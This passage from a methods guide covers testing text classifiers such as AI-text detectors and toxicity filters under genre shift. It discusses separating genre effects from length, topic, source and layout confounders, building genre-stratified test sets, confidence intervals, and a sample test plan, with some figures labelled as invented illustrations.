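Methods that use only the classifier's output did much worse on background shift, as Arora and colleagues' results would suggest. Baran and colleagues didn't include a separate language model to estimate density, so their test doesn't directly repeat the earlier comparison. Their background shift was also between collections of film and business reviews, so the genre stayed much the same. Text length differed greatly in some pairs, with averages of 10 words in one collection and 231 in another, which may have made unfamiliar texts easier to spot.

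The difference in AUROC affects how much text people have to review. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 90% of unfamiliar texts would also send reviewers about half of the familiar ones using the highest class probability, but about 23% using nearest neighbours.

The 2026 RoBERTa results show even more clearly the risk of relying on confidence. On unseen domains, 99.4% of the model's probabilities were at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Abstaining between those limits would have set aside only about 60 of 10,000 texts and left nearly all the false positives in place.

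Whatever the method, an unfamiliar register is not evidence for the positive label. A toxicity filter trained without archaic English should not label Deuteronomy toxic just because its wording is unusual, and an AI-text detector should not flag a poem for the same reason. Reviewers should see an abstention as "no decision", separate from positive results, and should not count it against the author. Otherwise, people who write in rare genres would still face more suspicion than others, even if the classifier never labelled their texts.

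## How can a genre effect be told apart from topic, source, length and formatting?

Suppose a detector flags 19% of human-written poems and 6% of human-written prose. That gap matters to an editor screening submissions, whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that verse caused the extra errors. The poems are probably shorter than the prose, have more line breaks, cover different topics and come from different websites. Any of these differences could be a confounder, something that varies with genre and also affects the score. The remedy depends on the cause, so a minimum length would help if short texts cause the errors, but not if rhyme does.

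Published results often don't separate genre from these other factors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked language models which company's model had written a text. One of them, Argon, was right for 94.7% of texts with 500 to 999 words and about 99% of longer ones. According to the paper, the longer texts also differed in genre and in which models wrote them, so the higher accuracy may not be due to length alone.

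An apparent genre effect can also be specific to one detector. *LLMTrace* (2025) tested two detectors that mark the machine-written parts of a text. One scored lower on poetry (F1 0.80) than on any other kind of text, but poetry was among the best kinds for the other (0.87). The poems' length, topics and sources therefore can't fully explain the first detector's low score.

### Matching for length

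The simplest way to remove a confounder is to compare texts that match on it. The table splits the invented results above by length.

| Human-written texts flagged | Short | Long | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poems | 180 of 900 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |
| Prose | 28 of 200 (14%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

Most of the poems are short and most of the prose is long. Drawing 200 short and 100 long texts at random from each genre would match the two on length. The detector would then flag about 50 of 300 poems (16.7%) and 32 of 300 prose texts (10.7%). The gap would fall from 13 points to 6, so the difference in length accounts for 7 points. The other 6 could come from the verse itself or from layout, topic or source.

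Matching discards data, which makes the estimated gap less precise. With 300 texts per genre, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gap runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points. Matching on broad categories also leaves some confounding, because a "short" poem may have 40 words and a "short" prose text 140.

Narrower bands reduce this problem. *StoryScope* (2026) tested classifiers on human stories (median 4,973 words) and machine stories (median 3,355 words). It divided the human stories into ten length bands of equal size and sampled machine stories to match those bands, which gave 1,377 of each. A classifier based on narrative features had a balanced accuracy of 0.932 before and after matching, and one based on style fell from 0.871 to 0.869. Length was not the main reason these classifiers could tell the stories apart.

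Another approach is to cut every text to the same length. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) did this at 64, 128 and 256 tokens, and its detector's AUROC on the same texts rose with each increase. But it had to leave out texts with fewer than 256 tokens, which would exclude most sonnets. Cutting can also introduce a difference in completeness, because the first 100 words of a contract would be compared with a whole 100-word poem.

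Genre also partly determines length, since a haiku is always short. A matched comparison helps to find the cause of the errors, but poets would still face the unmatched error rate of 19%.

### Same model, same task, different instructions

In the preprint *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, independent researcher Kirichenko (2026) tested how much a detector's score can change when the origin of the text stays the same. His Russian corpus has 1,882 documents, 1,079 written by language models and 803 by people.

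For the machine-written texts, he gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 45 writing tasks in analytics, commercial copy and search-engine text. Each model did each task twice under each of three briefs. One brief was neutral, one set strict editorial rules, and one required the model to avoid typical features of machine writing. One of the planned 1,080 texts is missing.

Four procedures then scored how machine-like each text was. The table shows how the average score changed from the neutral brief to the one about avoiding machine features.

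| Procedure | Change | Text looks |
|---|---:|---|
| Style index with fixed weights (0–100) | −1.77 | Less machine-like |
| Trained classifier (probability, 0–1) | −0.094 | Less machine-like |
| Average unpredictability of the tokens | +0.114 | Less machine-like |
| Language model as judge (0–100) | +0.52 | More machine-like |

None of the four 95% intervals includes zero, but the judge's result is weak evidence of a real disagreement. The judge gave 86% of the documents one of two scores, and its repeated runs agreed only moderately. A difference of half a point out of 100 is very small for such coarse scoring. The classifier's figure covers only the search-engine texts.

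The style index gives a clearer result because it is a weighted sum, so Kirichenko could calculate exactly how much each feature contributed. Layout features lowered it by 3.44 points and the other features raised it by 1.67. When he recalculated the index without layout, it rose by 2.03 points. The classifier's drop also disappeared when he retrained it without layout features. The index and the classifier had apparently responded more to changes in formatting than in wording.

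The judge scored only the prose, not the headings or lists, which may be why its score also rose. But the unpredictability measure used the same prose and moved in the opposite direction, so layout can't explain the whole disagreement.

Strict editorial rules raised the index by 3.28 points compared with the neutral brief. If templates have the same effect on human writing, contracts and official forms written by people would look more machine-like. The experiment doesn't test this, because models wrote all the texts in the comparison.

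#### The source predicted the label

Kirichenko also trained classifiers on one kind of information each to see which kinds could separate human from machine texts. He tested them on, for example, a genre, topic or source left out of training. The table gives medians over those tests.

| Information available | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Source identifier | 1.000 | 100% |
| All 22 style and layout features | 0.997 | 3.8% |
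| Four layout features | 0.978 | 1.2% |
| Genre | 0.667 | 100% |
| Length | 0.436 | 63% |

The identifier contains no information about the writing, but it ranked the texts perfectly because no source supplied both human and machine texts. It was useless at the usual threshold of 0.5, where it flagged every human document from an unfamiliar site. The AUROC of 0.997 for style and layout is therefore hard to interpret, because the classifier may have learned either how machines write or the conventions of particular websites.

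A fault in data collection can make a source effect look like a genre effect. In an earlier version of the corpus, many human texts contained repeated sentences, mostly because of extraction errors, and no machine text did. Of 60 articles from the news site Lenta, the classifier flagged all 28 with heavy repetition and none of the other 32. An analyst who saw only the average for news might have blamed journalistic style.

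#### A verdict that changed without a change of words

In another test, Kirichenko removed the bold markers from 60 documents. In one machine-written text, the cleaned text's 14,485 characters did not change, but his software now counted some lines as prose that it had treated as headings. The number of bold passages in the classifier's input fell from 76 to zero. The probability of machine authorship dropped from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions of the classifier that applied to this text.

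This was an extreme case. Across the 60 documents, the edit reversed an average of 2.3% of decisions. The case still shows that the program that prepares a text is part of the detector, so a comparison of genres should use the same version of that program throughout.

#### Formal register or science?

The classifier's median false positive rate on formal human texts was 6.6%, about four percentage points higher than on the other human texts in each test set. All 167 formal texts were scientific papers, and the corpus had no other scientific texts, so the higher rate could come from formal language or from some other property of scientific papers. These two explanations can't be separated using this corpus.

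The study has other limits, all of which Kirichenko discloses. He owns the style index, assigned the human sources to levels of editorial regulation by himself, and specified the other three procedures after seeing the index's result. Those choices affect the evidence about layout and sources less than they affect the disagreement between the four scores.

### A genre classifier on unfamiliar topics

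Topic can also mislead a genre classifier. Roussinov and Sharoff measured this in *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023), using about 1.7 million texts in six genres, including news, reviews and instructions.

They first trained a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on a separate collection of web pages. It found 25 groups, which they labelled "sports", "health", "religion" and so on. They then used the model to score every text on each topic. For sports, they built one training set from the texts in each genre with the highest sports scores and another from those with the lowest, keeping the number of texts per genre the same in both. They trained a classifier on each set and tested both on the same new texts about sports.

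The study used random 1,000-character extracts with numbers and punctuation removed, so length and most formatting can't explain the difference. The table shows F1 averaged over all topics. The last column shows the scores when synthetic texts are added to the off-topic training set.

| Model and texts per genre | Trained on topic | Trained off topic | Off topic plus synthetic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
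| RoBERTa, 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| BERT, 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| RoBERTa, 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| BERT, 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |

The gap is about 16 points with 1,000 texts per genre, and with only 30 texts per genre it is 25 to 30 points. (The paper's text gives a drop from 86.4 to 66.8 for the larger sets, which doesn't match its table.) In a small test in spring 2023, ChatGPT chose between two genres with 83% accuracy after on-topic examples, but its accuracy was 42%, no better than guessing, after off-topic ones.

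To make the synthetic texts, Roussinov and Sharoff trained a small text generator for each genre to reconstruct off-topic texts from ten of their keywords. They then gave it keywords from the missing topic, so that the review generator could produce reviews about sports, for example. The synthetic texts recovered roughly a fifth of the gap. One topic improved from 57.6 to 73.0, while others hardly changed. Synthetic texts generated without controlling the topic gave almost no improvement, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain.

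The study itself confounds genre with source, because it took each genre from a single collection, such as Amazon for reviews and Wikipedia for encyclopedia articles. A classifier's F1 of 94.9 may therefore partly reflect its ability to recognise the source rather than the genre. Roussinov and colleagues later tested GPT-4o and Claude on the same corpus, so their results have the same limitation.

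### Controlling for topic and source

The same topic scores can help isolate genre. A researcher could compare poems about war with news about war, and poems about gardens with articles about gardens, then average the differences. This works only where both genres cover the topic. In the 2023 corpus, legal topics occurred mostly in news, so there were few legal reviews to compare with it. Sermons pose a similar problem because the model's "religion" topic includes "god", "lord" and "church", which occur in sermons on almost any subject.

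Deleting the words that name a topic doesn't remove the topic's influence. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which topic affected four of ten common function words. The difference in sentence length between the writers reversed when they moved from culture to politics. With 22 measures chosen to be topic-neutral, a program could no longer identify the topic better than chance, but its accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%. Researchers can check any such control by trying to predict the topic from the remaining features.

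Separating genre from source takes planning, because many studies of style have equated the two, as *Textual Stylistic Variation* (2022) points out. Using several sources per genre shows how much sources within a genre differ. In the Russian study, the false positive rates for three news sites were 3.3%, 0% and 0%. Sources that publish more than one genre, such as a literary magazine with both poems and essays, are even better.

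If no single source contains both genres, a second source for the training genre can serve as a baseline. Suppose a detector trained on news from one site is 95% accurate on that site's news, 88% on news from a second site, and 80% on poems from a third. The change of site might then account for about 7 of the 15 points lost on poems. This estimate is rough because two poetry sites may differ more than two news sites do.

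### Equalising the layout

Layout can separate two classes almost perfectly for reasons unrelated to genre or authorship. Voznyuk and Grabovoy traced one such case to how researchers had collected scientific abstracts. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine texts had none. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2.2% of the machine ones.

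They removed these formatting differences before training by converting line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces and standardising quotation marks and dashes. RoBERTa models trained on the original abstracts had given every text the same label on four collections without these differences, for a macro F1 of 0.333. Models trained on the cleaned abstracts averaged 0.652 on the same collections. Scores on the original abstracts fell because the models could no longer use formatting to predict the label.

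Removing formatting from a poem also removes its line breaks, which are part of the genre. It is safer to test both poems printed as prose and prose broken into lines about as long as a poem's. If the false positive rate rises when line breaks are added and falls when they are removed, layout is responsible. If printing the poems as prose makes no difference, their words or punctuation are more likely to be the cause.

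Printing a poem as prose to test whether line breaks cause errors is unnecessary for some detectors. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that DeBERTa-v3 discards line breaks when it divides a text into tokens, so both versions of the poem give it identical input. RoBERTa keeps line breaks. If both models make errors on the same poems, line breaks alone can't be the cause, because DeBERTa-v3 never receives them.

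### Rewriting the same text

Rewriting the same text in another genre keeps the topic and source fixed, but a language model that does the rewriting also introduces other changes. It may correct spelling, smooth the grammar or change the length, and an AI-text detector could respond to these changes instead of the new genre. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that a rewrite may not isolate one property and recommends checks such as human annotation.

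In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction that rewrites each text twice. They developed it for reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers, but the idea also applies to detectors. Suppose a human prose text has a raw score of 1.0. A language model rewrites it as a poem, which scores 3.5, then rewrites the poem as prose, which scores 2.2.

| Comparison | Apparent effect of verse |
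|---|---:|
| Poem and original prose | 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 |
| Poem and rewritten prose | 3.5 − 2.2 = 1.3 |

Both texts in the second comparison carry the model's traces, so the traces' effects tend to cancel out. The researcher repeats this for many texts and averages the differences.

The rewriting method gives the right answer on average if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of genre. Both assumptions are doubtful here. A model may drop details to fit a metre and invent new ones when it returns to prose. Probabilities near 0 or 1 leave little room for effects to add up, so raw scores are a better choice. Human rewriters avoid the traces a model leaves, but they have their own habits.

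### A model with several factors

Matching on length, topic and source at once soon leaves very few texts. A regression can use all of them. For human-written texts, let $p_i$ be the probability that the detector flags text $i$:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{poem}_i+\beta_2\log(\text{length}_i)+\gamma_{\text{topic}(i)}+u_{\text{source}(i)}$$

Here $\text{poem}_i$ is 1 for a poem and 0 for prose, and each topic and source has its own adjustment. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates the difference in the log-odds of a false positive between a poem and prose of the same length, topic and source. If $\beta_1$ is 0.5, the odds of a false positive are about 1.65 times as high for the poem.

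The formula assumes that this odds ratio is the same for short and long texts. In the worked example, it is about 1.5 for short texts and 2.7 for long ones, even though the gap is 6 points at both lengths. An extra term for the combination of genre and length would let the ratio vary with length. The model also can't adjust for anything the researcher didn't record, such as the year of writing or an editor's corrections.

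Regression also can't supply comparisons that the data lack. Kirichenko planned three models of this general kind and got no usable estimates from any. The model for human texts had 22 columns of factors, but 15 were redundant because genre, source and level of regulation coincided so closely. He would have needed formal texts that were not scientific, or scientific texts in an informal register. Another thousand formal scientific papers would not have helped.

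## How do you build a test set that covers genre shift?

Random samples such as CORE contain too few poems, sermons and legal terms to measure a classifier's errors on them reliably, so a test set for genre shift needs a planned number of texts from each genre. Its builders should also define the labels and set the threshold before seeing any results, since choices made afterwards can easily favour the classifier.

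### Describe the use, then choose the genres

The first step is to write down which texts the classifier will receive, who writes them, and what happens to a text that it flags. The description should also state how much text the classifier scores at a time. For example, a toxicity filter that reads passages of up to 300 words would divide the median sermon in Pew's collection into 19 passages. If each harmless passage has a 1% chance of a false positive, independently of the others, the filter will flag at least one passage in about 17% of harmless sermons of that length. A test on single passages would measure the 1% rate but not the 17% rate that preachers would face.

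The next step is to choose the genres. An existing taxonomy, such as CORE's list of subregisters, helps developers notice kinds of text they wouldn't have thought of. A random sample of real submissions then shows which of these occur in practice. If a genre makes up 1% of submissions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, while a sample of 100 has a 63% chance.

The test set should include rare genres if errors on them would do serious harm. A platform might receive one sermon for every thousand reviews, but wrongly blocking a congregation's sermons could do more harm than delaying a few reviews. The texts within each genre should also vary in period and style.

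### Collect positives and negatives in every genre

If a genre's sample has no positives, a classifier that labels everything negative will look perfect on it. AUROC is also undefined when a sample contains only one class. Kirichenko evaluated his classifier on 18 held-out groups of texts, and five of them contained only one class.

The safest human-written texts for testing AI-text detectors date from before language models were in common use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false positives on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, so the check used the same genre as the study. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages from before 2022 in the same way.

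A language model may have memorised old texts that were public. Recent texts are less likely to be in its training data, but a machine may have written them. Old, unpublished texts such as application essays largely avoid both problems, and so does new writing that a researcher supervises.

Some genres contain almost no positive examples. Few software licences contain abuse, for example, so a developer who wants to measure recall on legal terms may have to ask someone to write toxic clauses. The developer should report results on these clauses separately from results on natural texts.

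### Add parallel rewrites and check the labels

Natural texts show how often a classifier makes errors on a genre as people write it. Parallel rewrites, like the four versions of the kettle complaint, help show whether register causes the errors. A writer who imitates a sermon may exaggerate its conventions, so the error rate on imitations is not an estimate of the rate on real sermons. A good test set includes both kinds of text and keeps their results separate.

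Readers who know the genre should then label every text without seeing the original label or the classifier's score. Their instructions have to suit the genre. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the prompt for labelling online comments defines a very toxic comment partly as "very likely to make you leave a discussion". That wording doesn't suit a contract, which isn't part of a discussion, or a sermon, which could make someone walk out without attacking anyone. A definition based on attacks, threats and calls for harm would work better across genres.

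If most readers give a rewrite a different label from the original, the pair no longer isolates the effect of register. It should be excluded from the paired comparison, but the rewrite can stay in the test set under its new label. The report should include how often this happened, because removing disputed pairs tends to leave the easier ones.

An automatic toxicity score is a poor substitute for these readers because it may have the same weaknesses as the filter under test. If a program does a first check, it may help to give it the original message and a reference rewrite along with the rewrite being scored. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared automatic toxicity scores for rewritten messages with human ratings in nine languages. Scores that used this extra text agreed better with the ratings in every language except English.

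### Keep training and test texts apart

A developer should assign each author, each source and each set of rewrites as a whole to either the training set or the test set, to avoid the overlap that ChangAn's random split allowed. For example, if the kettle review is in the training set, its sermon version should not be in the test set.

Contracts need an extra check because companies copy clauses from each other. A search for long shared sequences of words will find most copies, and the test set needs only one copy of each clause. Famous passages should form a separate group because a classifier's scores on them may reflect memorised wording. Errors on these passages still matter, since users will quote the Bible and paste in the MIT License. Using living poets, as ChangAn does, is one way to reduce the risk of memorisation in the main sample.

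Existing benchmarks may also overlap with a classifier's training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* excluded benchmark results with such an overlap when it estimated its detectors' error rates.

### Fix the threshold before testing

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* set detection thresholds using 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts from a development set. For each detector, it chose the threshold with the highest recall among those that flagged at most 5% of the human texts, then kept that threshold fixed on test sets from other benchmarks. A rise in false positives on a new benchmark therefore shows up in the results, whereas choosing a new threshold for each benchmark would have removed it.

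Choosing thresholds on the test texts can greatly change a comparison between detectors. *READER* (2026) compared its detector with others on a collection that includes legal texts, emails and complaints. Its lead in accuracy was 20 to 40 points when each competitor had one threshold, but only 5 to 15 points when each had a separate threshold for each domain. In both cases, the researchers chose the competitors' thresholds to maximise accuracy on the test set. Users don't have the correct labels, so they could not expect the same accuracy from those detectors.

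A threshold set on longer texts can also fail on shorter ones. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set thresholds on texts of 200 tokens, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. On texts of 10 tokens, about the length of a short haiku, Binoculars flagged 29% of the human texts and log-likelihood flagged 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average rate back to 5%, but none of the three detectors reached 80% recall at any length from 10 to 200 tokens.

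The threshold includes the rule for turning an output into a decision. In the admissions study, GPTZero rarely labeled the older essays "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised the false positive rate about tenfold. Users who act on "mixed" labels need a test that counts them.

### GENTLE: eight unusual genres

Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) built *GENTLE*, a small English test set of eight genres that language-processing programs seldom learn from. It has 26 documents and 17,799 tokens, with 2,000 to 2,500 tokens per genre. The programs they tested had trained on GUM, a corpus of 12 other genres, including news, fiction and conversation. A later version, *GUM Corpus V12*, lists 16 main genres plus the eight from GENTLE, which are used only for testing.

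The table shows the results in percent. Tagging is the share of words that the program labeled with the right part of speech, and parsing is the share that it attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation. The entity score is F1 for finding and classifying mentions of people, places and things. The discourse score measures how well the program identifies relations between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast.

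| Texts | Tagging | Parsing | Entities | Discourse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GUM, all test genres | 97.5 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 49.6 |
| GUM, news only | 97.9 | 87.5 | 68.6 | 56.4 |
| Dictionary entries | 90.7 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Esports commentary | 95.9 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 29.3 |
| Legal documents | 89.7 | 74.0 | 63.9 | 51.5 |
| Medical notes | 92.9 | 77.6 | 73.0 | 46.9 |
| Poetry | 91.5 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 30.9 |
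| Mathematical proofs | 78.8 | 65.6 | 82.7 | 41.7 |
| Syllabuses | 75.2 | 59.9 | 74.7 | 40.2 |
| Threat letters | 93.7 | 82.8 | 79.4 | 34.2 |

How hard a genre is depends on the task, although parsing was worse on all eight genres than on GUM. Legal documents had the lowest entity score of the eight but the highest discourse score, which was above GUM's average. Proofs were hard to parse, but their entities were the easiest to find because many are mathematical variables. News is not always the easiest genre, since the entity score was lower on GUM's news than on five of the unfamiliar genres.

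These samples are very small. According to *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025), the legal part consists of two Wikisource documents, so an oddity in either could change the result. A short extract can also mislead. The parser scored 87.6% on one opening extract of poetry, 200 to 250 tokens long, but 71.7% on all the poems. For the extract, it received correctly divided tokens and perhaps correct sentence boundaries, which may explain part of the difference.

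People also found some of the texts hard to label. When a second person analysed the opening extracts, the two annotators agreed on 84.7% of words by the parsing measure. They disagreed, for example, about whether the case number or the volume was the main element in the legal citation "410 U.S. 113". On the legal extract, the parser scored 82.8% and the second annotator scored 83.5%, but because the labels were unclear, this difference is weak evidence that the annotator was better.

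The programs in GENTLE date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones have made some progress on verse. In *THIVLVC* (2026), a standard Latin parser scored 57% on poetry and 82% on prose. A system that added a large language model scored 73% and 83%, reducing the gap from 25 points to 10. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) tested three parsers on 13 genres, and all three scored lowest on classical odes.

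None of these results measures whole-text classification, and a toxicity filter may label a poem correctly even if a parser gets its syntax wrong. Reusing GENTLE to test such a filter would also create a shortcut, because most of the toxic texts would probably be threat letters. A program that only detected threat letters would then score well.

### AraGenre: a fall from .934 to .526

GENTLE keeps GUM's tasks and labels but changes the genres. *AraGenre 2026* (El-Haj, Ezzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that also changed the labels. Entrants had to assign each Arabic text to a broad genre, such as religious, and a specific one, such as Quranic commentary. The official score is the average of the macro F1 scores on the two tasks.

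| Set | Texts | Broad genres | Specific genres | Kind of text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Training | 140 | 5 | 7 | Mostly synthetic |
| Development | 110 | 6 | 6 | Mostly synthetic |
| Final | 27,972 | 6 | 74 | Natural |

Entrants received definitions but no labelled examples for the 74 specific genres in the final set. The organisers could match the development and final entries of 13 teams. These teams' best development scores averaged .934, and their final scores averaged .526.

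This 41-point fall doesn't measure the effect of genre, because the final texts were also natural instead of synthetic, covered more dialects and had far more possible labels. Choosing each team's best development score also raises the development average. El-Haj and colleagues changed the conditions deliberately and warn against treating the two scores as samples from one distribution.

The development and final sets had the same six broad genres, so comparing only the broad scores would have removed one of these causes. The reported figures don't allow this, because the development average combines the broad and specific tasks, while in the final the 17 teams averaged .651 on broad genres and .324 on specific ones. To separate the other causes, the organisers could add natural texts from the six development genres and synthetic texts from the new ones. If scores fell on natural texts from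 the development genres, new genres would not be the main problem.

In the competition, near-perfect results on 110 mostly synthetic texts poorly predicted accuracy on natural ones. A few hundred natural texts from sources outside the final set would probably have predicted it better.

Test texts can also enter training without their correct labels. The second-placed team, HP, had a language model label the final test texts, then trained its own classifier on about 28,000 of these labels. This could be a sensible way to sort a fixed archive, but HP's score of .717 doesn't estimate how well the classifier would work on new texts, because it had already trained on the test texts.

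### How many texts does each genre need?

Suppose a filter makes no errors on $n$ independent harmless texts. If its true false positive rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.01$$

Zero errors on 300 texts is good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%. With one error, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in all four genres at once needs about 440 texts from each, with no errors in any genre.

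For other results, the simplest interval uses the standard error of a proportion. With a recall of 90% on 100 toxic texts,

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}}\approx0.059$$

so the estimate is uncertain by about six points in each direction. Cutting that to three points takes about 400 texts.

This formula is unreliable for small samples. If a filter makes no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 texts. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

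$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z$ is 1.96. For a recall of 90% on 100 texts, this gives 82.6% to 94.5%.

#### Related texts count for less

All these calculations assume independent texts, but ten passages from one preacher tend to share vocabulary and style. If every author supplies $m$ passages and the results for one author's passages have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

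$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 300 passages come from 30 preachers and results on the same preacher's passages have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 107. If the classifier makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is then nearly 3%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent passages would give. If each preacher's passages always got the same result, the effective size would be 30 and the bound about 10%. Taking one passage per author avoids this problem.

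The effect can be large in real tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled when he accounted for questions about the same passage being related. He recommends reporting the number of groups as well as the number of items. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals that account for this grouping.

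#### Paired rewrites give more precise comparisons

Grouping helps when the aim is to compare two registers. Suppose writers turn 100 harmless forum comments into sermon passages, and a filter gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---:|
| Flags both versions | 10 |
| Flags only the sermon | 12 |
| Flags only the comment | 2 |
| Flags neither | 76 |

The false positive rate is 12% on comments and 22% on sermons. If we treat the two sets as unrelated, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference is −0.3 to 20.3, which includes zero. Using the difference within each pair, which varies less, narrows the interval to about 2.9 to 17.1. Miller recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same questions.

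### What should the report include?

An overall rate can look acceptable while one genre does badly. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of 9,000 human-written news texts and 20% of 1,000 human-written poems:

$$\frac{90+200}{10{,}000}=2.9\%$$

The 95% interval for this figure is narrow, about 2.6% to 3.2%, but the figure is still a poor estimate for poems, which have a false positive rate of 20%. Poems make up a tenth of the texts and account for 69% of the false positives.

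An average that weights every genre equally would be 10.5%, but it depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the texts. In AraGenre's final set, 42 of the 74 specific genres are informative and three are legal, so informative genres get 57% of the weight in the macro F1 for specific genres and legal genres get 4%.

The main result should be a table with one row per genre. This one shows invented results for a toxicity filter tested on 450 harmless and 100 toxic texts in each genre, with a threshold set on separate forum comments. Brackets show 95% intervals.

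| Genre | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forum comments | 2.0% (1.1–3.8) | 88% (80–93) | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) |
| Poems | 6.0% (4.2–8.6) | 74% (65–82) | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) |
| Sermons | 12.0% (9.3–15.3) | 85% (77–91) | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) |
| Legal terms | 0% (0–0.8) | 91% (84–95) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |
| Reviews | 3.1% (1.9–5.2) | 86% (78–91) | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) |

Sermons have the highest false positive rate and poems have the lowest recall, so the report should name both. The filter separates harmless from toxic texts about equally well in these two genres, as measured by AUROC. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, raising the threshold on sermons until the false positive rate is 6% would lower recall to about 74%, the same as on poems. A new threshold would change which errors the filter makes on sermons, but it would not make the filter as accurate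 as it is on forum comments.

When a test set covers many genres, the worst result may be partly due to chance. If a filter's true false positive rate is 5% in each of 20 genres and each sample has 100 harmless texts, the highest observed rate will typically be about 9%. Testing the filter on a fresh sample from the worst genre shows how much of that result was chance.

A developer who can retrain the classifier should add a held-out genre test. For each genre, the developer trains one version without it and another with it, using the same total number of training texts, and tests both versions on the same texts. The gap between their scores estimates how much the missing genre matters. If the classifier belongs to someone else, the report should state which genres its training data contained, as far as outsiders can tell.

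### A test plan for a toxicity filter

Suppose a company hosts small websites where customers publish poems, sermons, legal terms and reviews. It wants to use a toxicity filter trained on forum comments to hold any passage that scores above a threshold until a moderator has read it. For this test, a passage is toxic if it attacks, threatens or demeans a person or group, or urges others to harm them. A passage that only describes or quotes abuse does not count as toxic.

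The company collects 450 harmless and 100 toxic passages in each of the four genres, and the same numbers of forum comments as a baseline.

| Genre | Harmless passages | Toxic passages | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Recent verse from magazines and personal sites, some of it violent or angry | Abusive lyrics and verses aimed at people or groups | Poetry editors |
| Sermons | Transcripts from several religions and denominations, some about sin and hell | Sermons that urge hatred or violence | Clergy and regular worshippers from those traditions |
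| Legal terms | Licences, leases and shop terms | Clauses written for the test, with results listed separately | Contract lawyers |
| Reviews | Reviews with every star rating, including furious complaints about products | Reviews that abuse staff or other customers | Review moderators |

The rest of the plan is also fixed before anyone runs the filter on the test texts:

- **Length and authors:** Each passage has 50 to 300 words. No author supplies more than one, and each genre has at least five sources. Where possible, the same source supplies both harmless and toxic passages.
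- **Famous texts:** Well-known scripture goes into a separate group. This group includes the passage from Deuteronomy that an earlier filter scored at 0.99, along with a modern translation of it.
- **Rewrites:** Writers turn 100 harmless and 100 toxic forum comments into all four genres, which gives 1,000 texts with the originals.
- **Labels:** Three readers label every text and the majority decides. For the 2,750 natural or specially written passages and the 1,000 texts in the rewrite sets, this takes 11,250 labels, or nearly 190 hours at a minute each.
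- **Whole documents:** The filter also reads 100 complete sermons and 100 complete contracts. Readers check every passage it flags, mixed with an equal number that it passed so that they don't know which are which. The company then counts the documents with at least one false positive.
- **Threshold:** The company chooses the threshold that flags 2% of 2,000 other harmless forum comments. It records the threshold, the version of the filter and the software that prepares the text.
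- **Standard for use:** In each genre, the whole 95% interval for the false positive rate must be below 5%, and the whole interval for recall must be above 75%.
- **Held-out genres:** If the company retrains the filter, it collects separate training texts in all four genres. It then leaves out one genre at a time.

By this standard, the filter in the invented example above would pass on legal terms, although its recall there was measured on clauses written for the test. It would fail on sermons because the whole interval for its false positive rate is above 5%. Poems and reviews would be undecided because at least one interval for each includes its limit. The company could settle those two with a second sample of a size fixed in advance. For sermons, it would have to change the filter or its threshold and then test on new sermons, because it would have already used the first set to find the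 problem.
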